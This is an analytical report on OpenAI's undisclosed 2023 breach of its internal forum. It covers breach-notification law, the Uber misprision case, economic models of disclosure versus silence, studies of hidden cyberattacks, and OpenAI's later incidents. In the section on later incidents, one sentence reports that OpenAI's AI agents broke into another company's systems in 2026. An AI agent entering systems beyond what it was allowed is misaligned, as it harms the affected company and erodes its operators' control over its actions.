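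When security rules require researchers to ask permission to see another team's results, both teams lose time and may repeat each other's failed experiments. Building access controls takes engineers' time away from products. According to EconoTimes, Reuters also reported that relatively open research practices help AI companies recruit staff and encourage creative work.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much strict controls would slow OpenAI's research, but a rough calculation shows when they would be worth having. Suppose they slow research by 5 per cent. After a year, the company would be 0.05 years behind where it would have been. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, it would have about 6 per cent less effective compute (10^0.025 is 1.06). Now suppose a successful theft would give a rival half a year of progress, or 1.8 times the effective compute. Half a year is ten times 0.05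 years, so the controls are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than ten percentage points.

That is a plausible reduction for a company whose staff think foreign governments could get in easily. But if the controls caused a 20 per cent slowdown, they would have to reduce the chance by 40 points, and few measures could do that. The dispute therefore depends partly on facts that outsiders lack, such as how much each control slows people down and how many attackers it stops.

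The calculation also leaves out differences between rivals that would matter to a company. When its research slows, OpenAI loses ground to every competitor, including Google and Anthropic, which are unlikely to break into its systems. Better security protects its lead only against rivals that would steal from it. If managers mainly worry about losing customers to other American companies, they may rationally choose weaker defences than the US government would want. DePue made a similar point when he wrote that it was "more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even against national adversaries.

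This argument has limits, because the same controls protect against criminals and dishonest employees, and a serious breach could drive away customers or disrupt the huge share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Reuters's sources thought that extra security could also complicate those offerings by slowing the companies down. Postponing the work causes disruption too, since in 2026 OpenAI had to divert a quarter of its product engineers to find and fix weaknesses.

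## Did any law in 2023 require OpenAI to report the breach?

On the reported facts, probably no law required OpenAI to report the breach. In early 2023 the United States had no general law requiring companies to disclose intrusions into their computers. It had narrower laws that depended on factors such as the kind of data taken or whether the company's shares traded publicly. Some of these clearly did not apply to OpenAI, and the rest can be ruled out only if the published account of what the intruder took is accurate.

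### Personal data in the forum

Breach notification laws require a company to tell people, and sometimes the authorities, when it has exposed personal data. OpenAI had its offices in San Francisco, so the most relevant one was Section 1798.82 of the California Civil Code (2022), in the version that took effect on 1 January 2023. It required a company to notify a Californian if an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal information, or if the company reasonably believed so. The company had to do this "without unreasonable delay", but the law set no fixed deadline.

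The statute defines personal information by a closed list, which does not include designs for AI models. The list covers a person's name combined with a social security number, a driving licence or other government identity number, a financial account number with its access code, medical or health insurance information, biometric or genetic data, or records from number-plate readers. A username or email address also counts if the intruder gets the matching password.

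OpenAI's executives reportedly kept quiet about the breach because the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners. California's breach notification law uses a similar test, but it protects the state's residents whether or not they are customers. *California Data Breach Notification Law*, a guide by the law firm Revision Legal, lists employees among the people the law covers. If the intruder had copied a payroll spreadsheet from a chat, OpenAI would have had to notify its Californian staff.

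A forum about AI technology would mostly have contained names and technical opinions, which don't count under the statute. But people at software companies sometimes paste passwords into chats. The statute also defines medical information as any information about a person's medical history, condition or treatment. Read literally, that includes a named employee's post about an upcoming operation. Nobody has reported that the intruder took anything of this kind. But the Times reported access to OpenAI's messaging systems, not only to the forum, and if the intruder read private messages too, it is more likely that they took such information.

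Even if the law applied, the public might not have learned of the breach. A company must send the state's attorney general a copy of its notice only if it has to notify more than 500 Californians, and OpenAI had a few hundred employees at the time. The staff meeting in April 2023 would not have been enough, because the law requires a written notice with set headings. However, a company can follow its own notification policy if that is equally prompt. So if the intruder took only employees' data, any violation would have been in how OpenAI notified its staff.

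The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a much broader range of breaches. According to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, it covers any breach of security that leads to unauthorised access to personal data. An employee's name beside a forum post is personal data. Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

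The GDPR probably did not apply to the forum. It applies to a company with no European establishment only when the company handles data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour. OpenAI therefore had to follow the regulation when handling the data of ChatGPT's European users, but a discussion among staff in San Francisco was a different activity. OpenAI did not announce its first foreign office, in London, until June 2023.

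The answer could be different if employees had pasted European users' conversations into the forum, perhaps to discuss a fault in ChatGPT. The report that the intruder took no customer information makes this unlikely. If the only European data was a few names attached to technical comments, OpenAI could have relied on the exception for low-risk breaches. It would still have had to record the breach internally, because Article 33 requires this even for breaches a company does not report.

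### Investors, infrastructure and partners

Securities law comes closer to covering a theft of designs because it focuses on what matters to investors. On 26 July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule on cyberattacks. Its Item 1.05 requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so the theft of a company's best ideas could qualify even if no customer lost anything.

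The SEC's rule did not cover OpenAI's breach. It applies only to public companies that report under the Securities Exchange Act, as Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* notes, and OpenAI was private. Incident reporting also began after the breach, on 18 December 2023 for most companies and 15 June 2024 for smaller ones. These dates come from JD Supra's *SEC issues final rule on cybersecurity*, which wrongly starts the four-day reporting period at discovery.

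The SEC's antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies even to private companies when they sell shares. It forbids lies and misleading half-truths, but it does not require a company to volunteer bad news. OpenAI could have violated the rule if, for example, it had assured an investor that nobody had broken into its systems. There is no public evidence that it did.

Congress had passed a broader reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), a year before the breach. It requires certain organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report substantial incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. But these duties begin only when the agency's final rule, which defines the organisations and incidents covered, takes effect. The agency had two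 years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. In April 2023 it had not yet proposed one, so no company had to report anything under CIRCIA.

OpenAI's contracts may have required it to notify its partners. Its agreements with Microsoft are not public, but technology companies often promise to tell each other about breaches that affect the other's confidential information, and some promise to report any serious incident. The narrower promise would not have applied if the intruder took nothing about partners, but the broader one might have. Nobody has reported what Microsoft knew, so OpenAI may have complied. If OpenAI broke such a promise, that was a matter between the two companies.

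Two of the laws above also require companies to notify business partners. In California, a company that holds personal information owned by another business must tell that business immediately after discovering a breach, and the GDPR has a similar rule for companies that process data on another's behalf. Both rules apply only to personal data, so neither covers a leaked model design.

### Why a victim need not call the police

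Stealing trade secrets has been a federal crime since the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and since 2016 the owner has also been able to sue the thief in federal court. The owner may decide not to sue, and American law does not generally require victims or witnesses to report a crime. The exceptions mostly protect people who may be unable to protect themselves, as when teachers must report suspected child abuse.

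In 2023, no federal law required companies to report thefts of commercial AI research. Breach laws require companies to warn people whose identity numbers have leaked so that they can watch their bank accounts, but a company that loses its own designs already knows about the loss. This reason for not requiring a report is weaker if the designs affect national security, as some OpenAI employees feared. Classified information has its own reporting rules because its loss can harm national security.

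The federal law against misprision of felony might seem to have required OpenAI to report the breach. It applies to someone who knows of a federal felony and "conceals and does not as soon as possible make known" the crime to the authorities. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Breaking into a company's computers to steal valuable information is usually a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and OpenAI's executives knew about the break-in but did not report it.

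The statute applies to someone who conceals a crime "and" fails to report it. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), the appeal ruling in the best-known case of a hidden data breach, paraphrases the statute with "or", which would make silence a crime by itself. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had already rejected that reading in *United States v. Ciambrone* (1984), which the 2025 ruling cites on another point. *Ciambrone* required prosecutors to prove that the defendant took an affirmative step to conceal the crime, beyond failing to report it.

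### Uber's 2016 breach

Joseph Sullivan, the head of security at the ride-hailing company Uber, took several such steps. In 2014 a hacker found a login key in publicly visible code on GitHub and used it to download data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, then began investigating Uber's security. Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, in 2015. He gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's data security and testified about the company's use of encryption.

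In October 2016 hackers used much the same method to take the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Both items are on California's list, so this was the kind of data that breach notification laws are meant to cover, unlike the contents of OpenAI's forum. Sullivan responded, "we can't let this get out", according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026).

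Sullivan and his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, though he knew some of it was not. When Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

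In October 2022, a few months before the intrusion at OpenAI, a jury convicted Sullivan of misprision and of obstructing the FTC's investigation. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation in May 2023, shortly after OpenAI's staff meeting, and said that the next such defendant would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis". OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew about the case, which was being heard in their own city. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025 and amended its opinion that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's final appeal on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

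Sullivan argued that the agreement with the hackers authorised their access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit held that access is authorised only if the hacker has permission at the time. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have made the breach of its forum lawful by later making an agreement with the intruder.

Sullivan's argument about silence is more relevant to OpenAI. He said that if the jury convicted him of obstruction for withholding information, prosecutors should have had to prove that he had a duty to give it to the FTC. The court did not decide whether he was right, because Uber had conceded that it had such a duty and the judges were certain that the jury had found Sullivan responsible for making Uber violate it. The ruling leaves open whether someone with no duty to disclose can obstruct an investigation just by staying silent.

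Obstruction also requires a pending proceeding that the defendant knows about. No federal investigation of OpenAI was publicly known in April 2023. No one has reported that the company paid the intruder, falsified records or lied to an official about the breach. Its executives told the staff about the breach, which would weaken any claim that they concealed a crime. On those facts, a prosecution like Sullivan's would have had very little basis.

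### The FTC's questions in July 2023

Three months later the FTC was investigating OpenAI too. On 13 July 2023 The Washington Post published a leaked civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, in which the FTC asked OpenAI about its privacy and security practices. The demand covered a bug on 20 March that had shown some ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and some payment details. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, the agency also asked about any other security incidents.

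If that reading is correct, the demand covered the forum breach, and OpenAI had to either disclose it or contest the request. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI facing FTC investigation over potentially deceptive business practices* (2023) describes a narrower question, about incidents that may have affected the company's language models. OpenAI could reasonably have left the breach out of its answer to that question if the intruder never reached the systems that housed its AI.

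Sam Altman responded that OpenAI was confident it followed the law, as Hamilton reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (2023). OpenAI's answers to the FTC have never become public. It may have told the agency about the breach in the summer of 2023, a year before the public heard of it. The Times reported that OpenAI informed nobody in law enforcement, but a reporter might not count a civil consumer agency as law enforcement. There is no evidence that OpenAI deliberately hid the breach when answering a question that covered it, but if it did, its position would have been much closer to Uber's.

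In a May 2022 blog post, the FTC's staff argued that hiding a breach can be an unfair or deceptive practice, even where no notification law applies, if people needed the information to protect themselves. This argument would be hard to apply to stolen model designs, because a warning would not have helped ChatGPT's users protect themselves.

### How firm the answer is

The SEC's rule and CIRCIA certainly did not require a report, because neither was in force. The conclusion about breach notification laws is less certain because it depends on what the intruder took, which outsiders cannot check. The public record contains too little information to support a conclusion about contracts or the FTC's questions. Several unpublished facts could still show that OpenAI had a duty to tell someone, or that it broke the law by hiding the breach.

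| Missing fact | Possible legal consequence | Who would have been entitled to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the messages contained passwords, identity numbers or medical details | Notice under California law | The people affected, probably staff |
| Whether they contained European users' data | A report under the GDPR | A data protection authority |
| What OpenAI had promised its partners | Notice under contract | Microsoft or another partner |
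| What the FTC asked and how OpenAI answered | Obstruction, if OpenAI deliberately hid the breach | The FTC |
| Whether OpenAI paid the intruder or falsified records | Misprision, if it did so to conceal a felony | Federal authorities |

The first of these is the most likely to matter, because staff messages can easily contain a password or a medical detail. But most of these duties would have led to a private notice, so OpenAI could have complied and still told the public nothing, unless the intruder had taken personal data on many more people.

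## What makes a company disclose a breach or keep it quiet?

If the law left the decision to OpenAI, its executives had to weigh the harm that disclosing the breach would do to the company against the benefits. They had to decide separately whether to tell law enforcement and whether to tell the public, since a company can report a theft without announcing it. OpenAI did not report the breach to law enforcement or announce it publicly.

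OpenAI's silence towards the public is easy to explain. Announcing a theft of company secrets brings immediate bad publicity, and most of the benefit goes to other companies and the government. Research on listed companies also suggests that managers tend to hide serious attacks when outsiders have little reason to suspect one. These reasons are much weaker for a confidential report to the FBI, so it is harder to explain why OpenAI didn't make one.

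### The public and law enforcement

| | Telling the public | Telling law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Costs to the company | Lost customers, lawsuits, a lower valuation, hints for other attackers | Staff time, less control over the investigation, some risk of publicity |
| Benefits to the company | Control over how the news comes out, protection against charges of a cover-up | Help in identifying the thief, evidence of good faith if the news gets out |
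| Benefits to others | Customers can protect themselves, and other companies can check their systems | Agencies can connect the case with others and warn likely targets |

The benefits of disclosing a breach depend on what the intruder took. A warning about leaked model designs would not have helped OpenAI's customers, but it could have helped other AI companies, whose messaging systems the same person might also have broken into. Those companies were competitors, so OpenAI had no commercial reason to warn them.

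A company that goes to law enforcement mainly gives up control. Investigators may ask for copies of its systems, and a trial would put the theft on the public record. In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) model reporting to government authorities, and the main drawbacks for companies are also paperwork and publicity. They note that bills then before the US Congress offered companies some protection from liability for sharing information about breaches with the government.

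### When silence is cheaper

A simple model shows how a company that cares only about its own costs would decide whether to go public. It needs five quantities:

- L, the harm the news does to the company, such as lost customers and lawsuits
- R, the extra cost of disclosing now, such as alerting other attackers to a weakness
- B, the benefit to the company of disclosing
- C, the penalty for having hidden the breach, if it comes out
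- p, the chance that it comes out anyway

Disclosing costs the company L + R − B. Silence costs nothing unless the breach comes out, and then it costs L + C, so its average cost is p(L + C). Silence is therefore cheaper when

p < (L + R − B) / (L + C)

Suppose L is 10, R is 2, B is 1 and C is 15. Disclosing costs 11 and exposure costs 25, so silence has a lower expected cost when p is below 11/25, or 0.44. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for OpenAI.

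A harsher penalty for concealment makes silence less attractive. If C rose to 45, the threshold would fall to 0.20. If C were zero, the threshold would be 1.1, and the company would do better to stay silent even if exposure were certain. More harmful news has the opposite effect. If L were 40 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 0.75. The companies with the worst news therefore have the most reason to risk staying silent, unless worse news is also more likely to leak or brings a harsher penalty.

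The company's calculation leaves out the benefit of disclosure to others. Suppose disclosure is worth 6 to other companies and the state, which can look for the same intruder and learn from the victim's mistakes. If the company counted this benefit as its own, its loss from disclosing would fall from 11 to 5, and the threshold would fall to 5/25, or 0.20. So when the chance of exposure is between 0.20 and 0.44, the company does better by staying silent, even though disclosure would be better once the benefit to others is counted. The gap could be wider, because some of the company's losses are gains for others, such as when a customer moves to a safer competitor.

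OpenAI's executives had told staff about the breach, so the chance of exposure depended heavily on them. Suppose that 400 employees knew and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^400, or 33 per cent, and the company would still be better off staying silent. If each had a 2 in 1,000 chance, the figure would be 55 per cent, and the company would be better off disclosing. A company that wants to hide a breach therefore has a reason to tell few of its employees, even though they could help prevent the next one. OpenAI's executives deserve some credit for telling their staff.

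With the same numbers, a confidential report to law enforcement can cost the company less than silence. If p is 0.30, silence costs 7.5 on average (0.30 × 25). A report might raise p to 0.35, because more people would know, but would also make the company look better if the news came out. If that reduced C from 15 to 10, the average cost would be 7 (0.35 × 20). The report would then be worth making if the paperwork cost less than 0.5, even if the authorities never caught anyone. If the report didn't help the company's reputation, the average cost would be 8.75, slightly more than for silence but less than the 11 for an announcement.

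### Why silence does not give a company away

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to disclose bad news even when no law requires it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how suspicion can lead companies to disclose what they know. In a simple example, every company in a market has had a breach, the damage is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors know that each company knows its own figure. A company can stay silent but cannot lie.

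If damage is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across breached companies, and investors assume that silent companies have suffered the average, 50, every company with less damage gains by publishing its figure. The companies still silent then have damage between 50 and 100, so investors assume 75, and every company below 75 publishes. This continues until only the worst-hit company has no reason to publish.

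The argument fails if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose publishing the damage figure costs a company 10, perhaps because it helps competitors. A company with damage of 80 then loses 90 by disclosing. If all the companies above 80 stay silent, investors assume a silent company has lost 90. Companies above 80 therefore keep quiet, and investors can't tell whether a silent company has terrible damage or has merely bad damage and is avoiding the cost of publishing it.

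Ronald Dye found in 1985 that companies can keep bad news quiet because outsiders often do not know whether they have any news to report. Suppose that 80 companies in 100 have had a breach, with damage spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the 40 with damage below 50 disclose it. Of the 60 silent companies, 40 are hiding a breach, with average damage of 75. Investors cannot tell which ones, so they mark down every silent company by two-thirds of 75, or 50. A company with damage above 50 therefore loses less by staying silent. If only 20 companies in 100 have had a breach, the markdown for silence falls to about 10, and nine in ten of the breached companies keep quiet.

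Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) argue in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* that Dye's assumption fits cyberattacks well because outsiders seldom see an attack happen. The assumption fits OpenAI in 2023 even better, because the company had no public share price for investors to mark down and outsiders had no reason to find its silence suspicious.

### Evidence from attacks that companies hid

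Amir and colleagues tested whether companies disclose small losses and hide large ones, as in Dye's theory. They combined two databases and got 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, the company knew about the attack for at least two days but did not disclose it before an outsider discovered it. In the remaining 86, outsiders found the attack and the company either called it immaterial or did not respond.

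| Average | Attacks the company disclosed | Attacks the company withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days, relative to the market | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Change over a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity of the attack, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Damage as a share of market value, by the company's own estimate | 0.62% | 1.81% |
| Number of financial analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

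Shares in companies that had kept quiet for at least two weeks fell further, by 4.83 per cent in the month after discovery. Listed companies already had to disclose attacks that did material damage, so many of these managers were hiding bad news despite a duty to report it. A private company like OpenAI has no such duty, so it would probably disclose even less.

The figures support the theory, but not conclusively. The difference in severity is small, and damage estimates were available for only 32 of the 190 disclosed and withheld attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, although the results held when the researchers tried to separate this effect from that of the damage. A harder problem is that the sample includes only hidden attacks that somebody discovered. Serious attacks may be easier to discover, for example because customers notice fraud, so the 47 in the sample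 may be worse than the attacks that companies hid successfully.

Amir and colleagues also used share prices to estimate how suspicious investors have to be before a manager discloses an attack. They assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager will admit to, so the largest is twice the average, or 1.44 per cent. At that limit, the shares fall by the same amount whether the manager discloses the attack or investors mark them down for silence. Since hidden attacks cost 3.56 per cent on average, the markdown reaches 1.44 per cent when investors put the chance of a hidden attack at about 40 per cent. The similarity to the 0.44 in the cost model is a coincidence, because p is the chance that investors will find out about an attack, not their estimate of the chance that one has already happened.

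Managers most often justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but their real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, according to *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary by the same researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Lawsuits follow almost every disclosure. Yet 22 per cent of the companies that disclosed were in high-technology industries, where the risk of litigation is high, compared with 9 per cent of those that kept quiet. Both findings can hold because people can sue a company over the breach itself, which raises L, or over hiding it, which raises C. High-technology companies may also be better at finding and repairing breaches.

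About three-quarters of the attacks exposed confidential information such as card numbers, medical records or passwords. When thieves use that kind of data, banks or customers eventually notice. A competitor that uses a stolen training method leaves no such trace, so a company that has lost only its own secrets can expect a lower chance of being found out than most companies in the study.

### Newer estimates of hidden breaches

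*The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) looked for breaches on the dark web, a part of the internet that is reached with special software and where criminals trade stolen data. It tracked offers to sell data from companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 2020 and early 2025. Such offers rose by about 36 per cent in the 24 weeks before a company disclosed a breach. The paper also found similar surges with no disclosure afterwards. These "shadow breaches" were about as common as disclosed ones, and share prices fell after them too.

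Some sellers offer old or invented data, so a surge doesn't always mean there was a breach. Some companies may also have been unaware of their breaches, since those that said they monitored the dark web were more likely to disclose. The method would probably miss a case like OpenAI's, because a thief with model designs might sell them privately or not at all.

Even companies that disclose tend to be slow. Brau and colleagues report an average of 89 days between discovery and disclosure, among companies that gave the dates. In one case, attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and took data from 30 companies on the exchange at the same time. The first of these companies disclosed the theft after four or five months, and the largest group took more than a year. The timing of the attack cannot explain these differences, though some companies may have discovered the theft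 later than others.

CIO Dive (2026) reports a much wider gap for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The security company BlackFog counted 264 attacks in the first three months of 2026 that were publicly disclosed and 2,160 that were not. The count relies on websites where criminals list their victims, and they may exaggerate. BlackFog sells security products, so it may also benefit from alarming numbers.

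Some managers may be overestimating the harm of disclosure. An early study cited by Laube and Böhme found that companies lost 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. Companies that disclosed promptly in 2010–2015 lost only 0.33 per cent over three days. *The Effect of Ransomware Disclosure on Stock Prices* (Biedova, 2025) found that share prices did not always fall after companies disclosed ransomware attacks. The result varied with the severity of the attack, the media coverage and whether the disclosure was voluntary. If L were only 2 in the worked example, the threshold would be 0.18, and silence would make sense only for a company confident of keeping the secret.

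### Whether a duty to report changes the calculation

Laube and Böhme studied how to make companies obey a law requiring them to report breaches to an authority. In their model, a company that reports a breach pays a disclosure cost D. If it hides the breach and an auditor discovers it, the company pays D plus a fine S. Reporting becomes worthwhile once the chance of an audit reaches D/(D + S), which is the threshold in the cost model when R and B are zero.

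No fine is large enough to make companies disclose breaches unless regulators also audit them. If the fine equals the cost of disclosure, regulators have to audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so it would have needed 40,000 audits. Tripling the fine would halve that number, but it would also hurt honest companies, because an auditor cannot tell whether a company hid a breach or never noticed it. In the researchers' main example, detection systems miss a fifth of all breaches.

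In Laube and Böhme's model, a company gets no benefit from its own report, which the authority uses to warn others. It benefits only when other companies report. They conclude that a reporting law is worth its costs only if the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice, and they found no evidence on whether authorities are. Their model leaves out employees and journalists, who can expose a hidden breach without an audit, as they did at OpenAI, though only after fifteen months.

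Evidence on the effect of legal duties to disclose is mixed. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) examined whether managers of attacked companies sold shares before investors learned of the attack. Managers were less likely to do so where state law clearly required the company to report an attack than where it left more to their discretion. Clear duties therefore seem to limit at least one way managers can exploit an undisclosed attack.

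But companies can also appear to meet a deadline by misreporting when they discovered the breach. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined 250 incidents between 2010 and 2021 for which companies had reported a discovery date. In 24 per cent of them, insiders sold unusual amounts of stock shortly before that date, for about $1 million on average. The sellers avoided losses of 4.8 per cent. The most likely explanation is that some managers knew of the breach earlier than their companies admitted. The pattern was more common when the attack was severe or the company faced a deadline, and less common when the company had strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits.

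A company can also comply without saying much. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) examines the annual reports of 61 listed American companies that suffered ransomware attacks between 2018 and 2021. Only 75 per cent of the companies mentioned ransomware at all, even as a possible future risk. Some of the others may have described the attack in vaguer terms, such as a "cyber incident". In the year of the attack, 55 per cent described how they had responded to an incident.

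### Google in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013

Google detected an intrusion in mid-December 2009 and announced it less than a month later. In *A new approach to China* (2010), David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, wrote that an attack "originating from China" had led to the theft of intellectual property. Google had found that the attackers also targeted at least twenty other large companies. It was notifying them and working with the American authorities.

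Drummond did not specify what the intruders had stolen. He wrote much more about their apparent attempt to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, which had mostly failed. He also announced that Google would stop censoring its search results in China, even if that meant closing its Chinese site. He stopped short of blaming the Chinese government. The next day, Villeneuve (2010) noted in *Google's New Approach* that the government's role was unclear.

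In early 2013, Microsoft discovered an intrusion by a group of hackers that had already broken into Apple, Facebook and Twitter. It confirmed the intrusion on 22 February, more than a week after the first news stories about the group's attacks. Thomlinson (2013), in *Recent Cyberattacks*, wrote that the company had found malicious software on "a small number of computers" and had no evidence that the attack had affected customer data.

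He did not mention that the hackers had got into Microsoft's database of flaws in its software, including serious ones it had not yet fixed. Five former employees revealed this more than four years later, in Reuters' *BACK IN 2013* (2017). They said little more than a password had protected the database. Anyone who copied it could have broken into other organisations' computers until Microsoft fixed the flaws, which probably took months.

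According to the former employees, Microsoft investigated the danger by comparing later attacks with the dates when flaws had entered the database and when it had fixed them. Attackers had used some of the same flaws, but Microsoft concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere, which helped justify its silence. Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to rule out a connection. It relied on automatic crash reports, and sophisticated attacks usually do not cause crashes.

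The two companies faced different incentives. Google was already warning at least twenty other companies, so the news could easily have come out even if Google had said nothing. Disclosing the attack also helped Google explain its change of policy in China and present itself as a defender of its users. Microsoft had only an embarrassing lapse to announce. Its competitors had made the wider attack public, but apparently only insiders knew about the database. Microsoft admitted the part that outsiders could easily suspect and kept quiet about the rest, as Dye's theory would predict.

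Microsoft's position was also more awkward because its customers could not repair the flaws themselves. An early announcement would have told other hackers that a list of the flaws was in circulation. But the public had more at stake than in Google's case. Eric Rosenbach, a senior Pentagon official for cybersecurity in 2013, told Reuters that the information was like a "skeleton key" to hundreds of millions of computers. Neither he nor Mark Weatherford, his counterpart at the Department of Homeland Security, had known of the theft. Microsoft may have told other officials, but warning these two in confidence would have let the government protect its networks without alerting more hackers.

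In 2015 the nonprofit Mozilla, which develops the Firefox web browser, found that an attacker had got into its database of software flaws, including ten severe ones that it had not fixed. The attacker had used one of them against Firefox users. Mozilla published extensive details and urged people to act. Companies can therefore disclose this kind of theft, although Mozilla had a more urgent reason to do so because its users had been attacked. A Mozilla executive also cited its mission of openness. A nonprofit mission was evidently not enough to make OpenAI disclose its breach, even though a nonprofit board controlled the company and knew about it.

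OpenAI's choice resembles Microsoft's more than Google's. OpenAI and Microsoft both lost internal information and emphasised that customer data was safe, and both secrets came out when insiders talked to journalists. But the information stolen from Microsoft could have been used directly against its customers, so OpenAI had a better excuse for not warning the public. Still, OpenAI was more secretive, since Microsoft at least admitted that someone had broken in.

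### How far the case for silence goes

A company has good reasons to keep quiet at first. Intruders who learn that they have been noticed can delete evidence or hide deeper in the company's systems. Early findings are also often wrong, and announcing them may frighten people needlessly or reassure them falsely. Thomlinson said Microsoft had chosen not to make a statement while it was gathering information.

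Publicity can also invite further attacks. Lin and She report that critics of early disclosure rules say they force companies to reveal weaknesses before they can repair them. Brau and colleagues report a similar worry that detailed disclosures show criminals how to attack. Announcing a theft of secrets can also make the secrets easier to sell. A public statement from OpenAI would have helped a thief trying to sell its research convince buyers that it was genuine.

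These arguments mostly justify delay. When Sony briefly postponed disclosing a breach of 77 million PlayStation accounts in 2011, it said it needed time to fix vulnerabilities. Amir and colleagues accept that a company may need a few days for this, but the explanation becomes less plausible as time passes. OpenAI says it had dealt with its breach in 2023, yet it said nothing publicly until the Times published its story in July 2024. By then silence protected little, unless an investigation was continuing or the thief was still looking for a buyer.

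The risk of advertising a weakness also depends on how much a company reveals. Google disclosed that intruders had stolen intellectual property, but not what they took or how they got in. OpenAI could have published a similar statement once it had fixed the problem. Potential buyers would still have learned that stolen research existed, but the statement would not have shown other hackers how to get more.

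Protecting an investigation is a poor reason not to tell law enforcement. The FBI can demand records from internet companies and compare an intrusion with others, which OpenAI could not do alone. Investigators sometimes ask a victim to delay an announcement, but Amir and colleagues found no such request in the 47 cases where companies withheld news of an attack.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for not going to the FBI. Its executives believed the intruder was a private individual and may have expected the FBI to give the case little attention. They may also have worried that a report would attract regulators to a company that had just become famous. Uber's experience could have made them more cautious about contacting federal agencies, although prosecutors charged Uber's head of security for hiding a breach, not for reporting one.

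## How did OpenAI handle its other security incidents, from 2023 to 2026?

OpenAI was more open about most of its other known incidents than about the forum breach. It explained a leak of ChatGPT users' data within days in March 2023, and in July 2026 it announced that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. But it said nothing about a related episode on a German wiki until Reuters reported it that September. In most of the cases that OpenAI announced promptly, someone outside the company already knew that something had happened. There are too few cases to tell whether OpenAI disclosed them because outsiders knew or because of the harm.

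### Two leaks of customer data

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their chat histories and posted screenshots online. OpenAI took the service offline that day. Sam Altman acknowledged the fault on Twitter two days later, and on 24 March the company published a technical explanation. A bug in open-source software had mixed up users' data. The bug might also have shown strangers the names, email addresses and last four card digits of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI said it was contacting those subscribers.

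The leak happened within weeks of the staff meeting about the forum breach. The Times's two sources said OpenAI kept the breach quiet because the intruder had taken no information about customers, which fits its decision to disclose the leak. But OpenAI could not have kept the leak secret anyway, because users saw it first.

OpenAI told the public about the leak but, according to Italy's data protection authority, did not notify the authority as the law required. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for that reason. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

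In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI paid to analyse how people used its website for software developers. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating. It gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the incident the next day, contacted the people affected and stopped using Mixpanel.

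This announcement did OpenAI relatively little harm. The failure was at a supplier, Mixpanel, and the attacker got no chats, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel also had other customers to warn, so the news would probably have come out even if OpenAI had said nothing.

### The breach of Hugging Face

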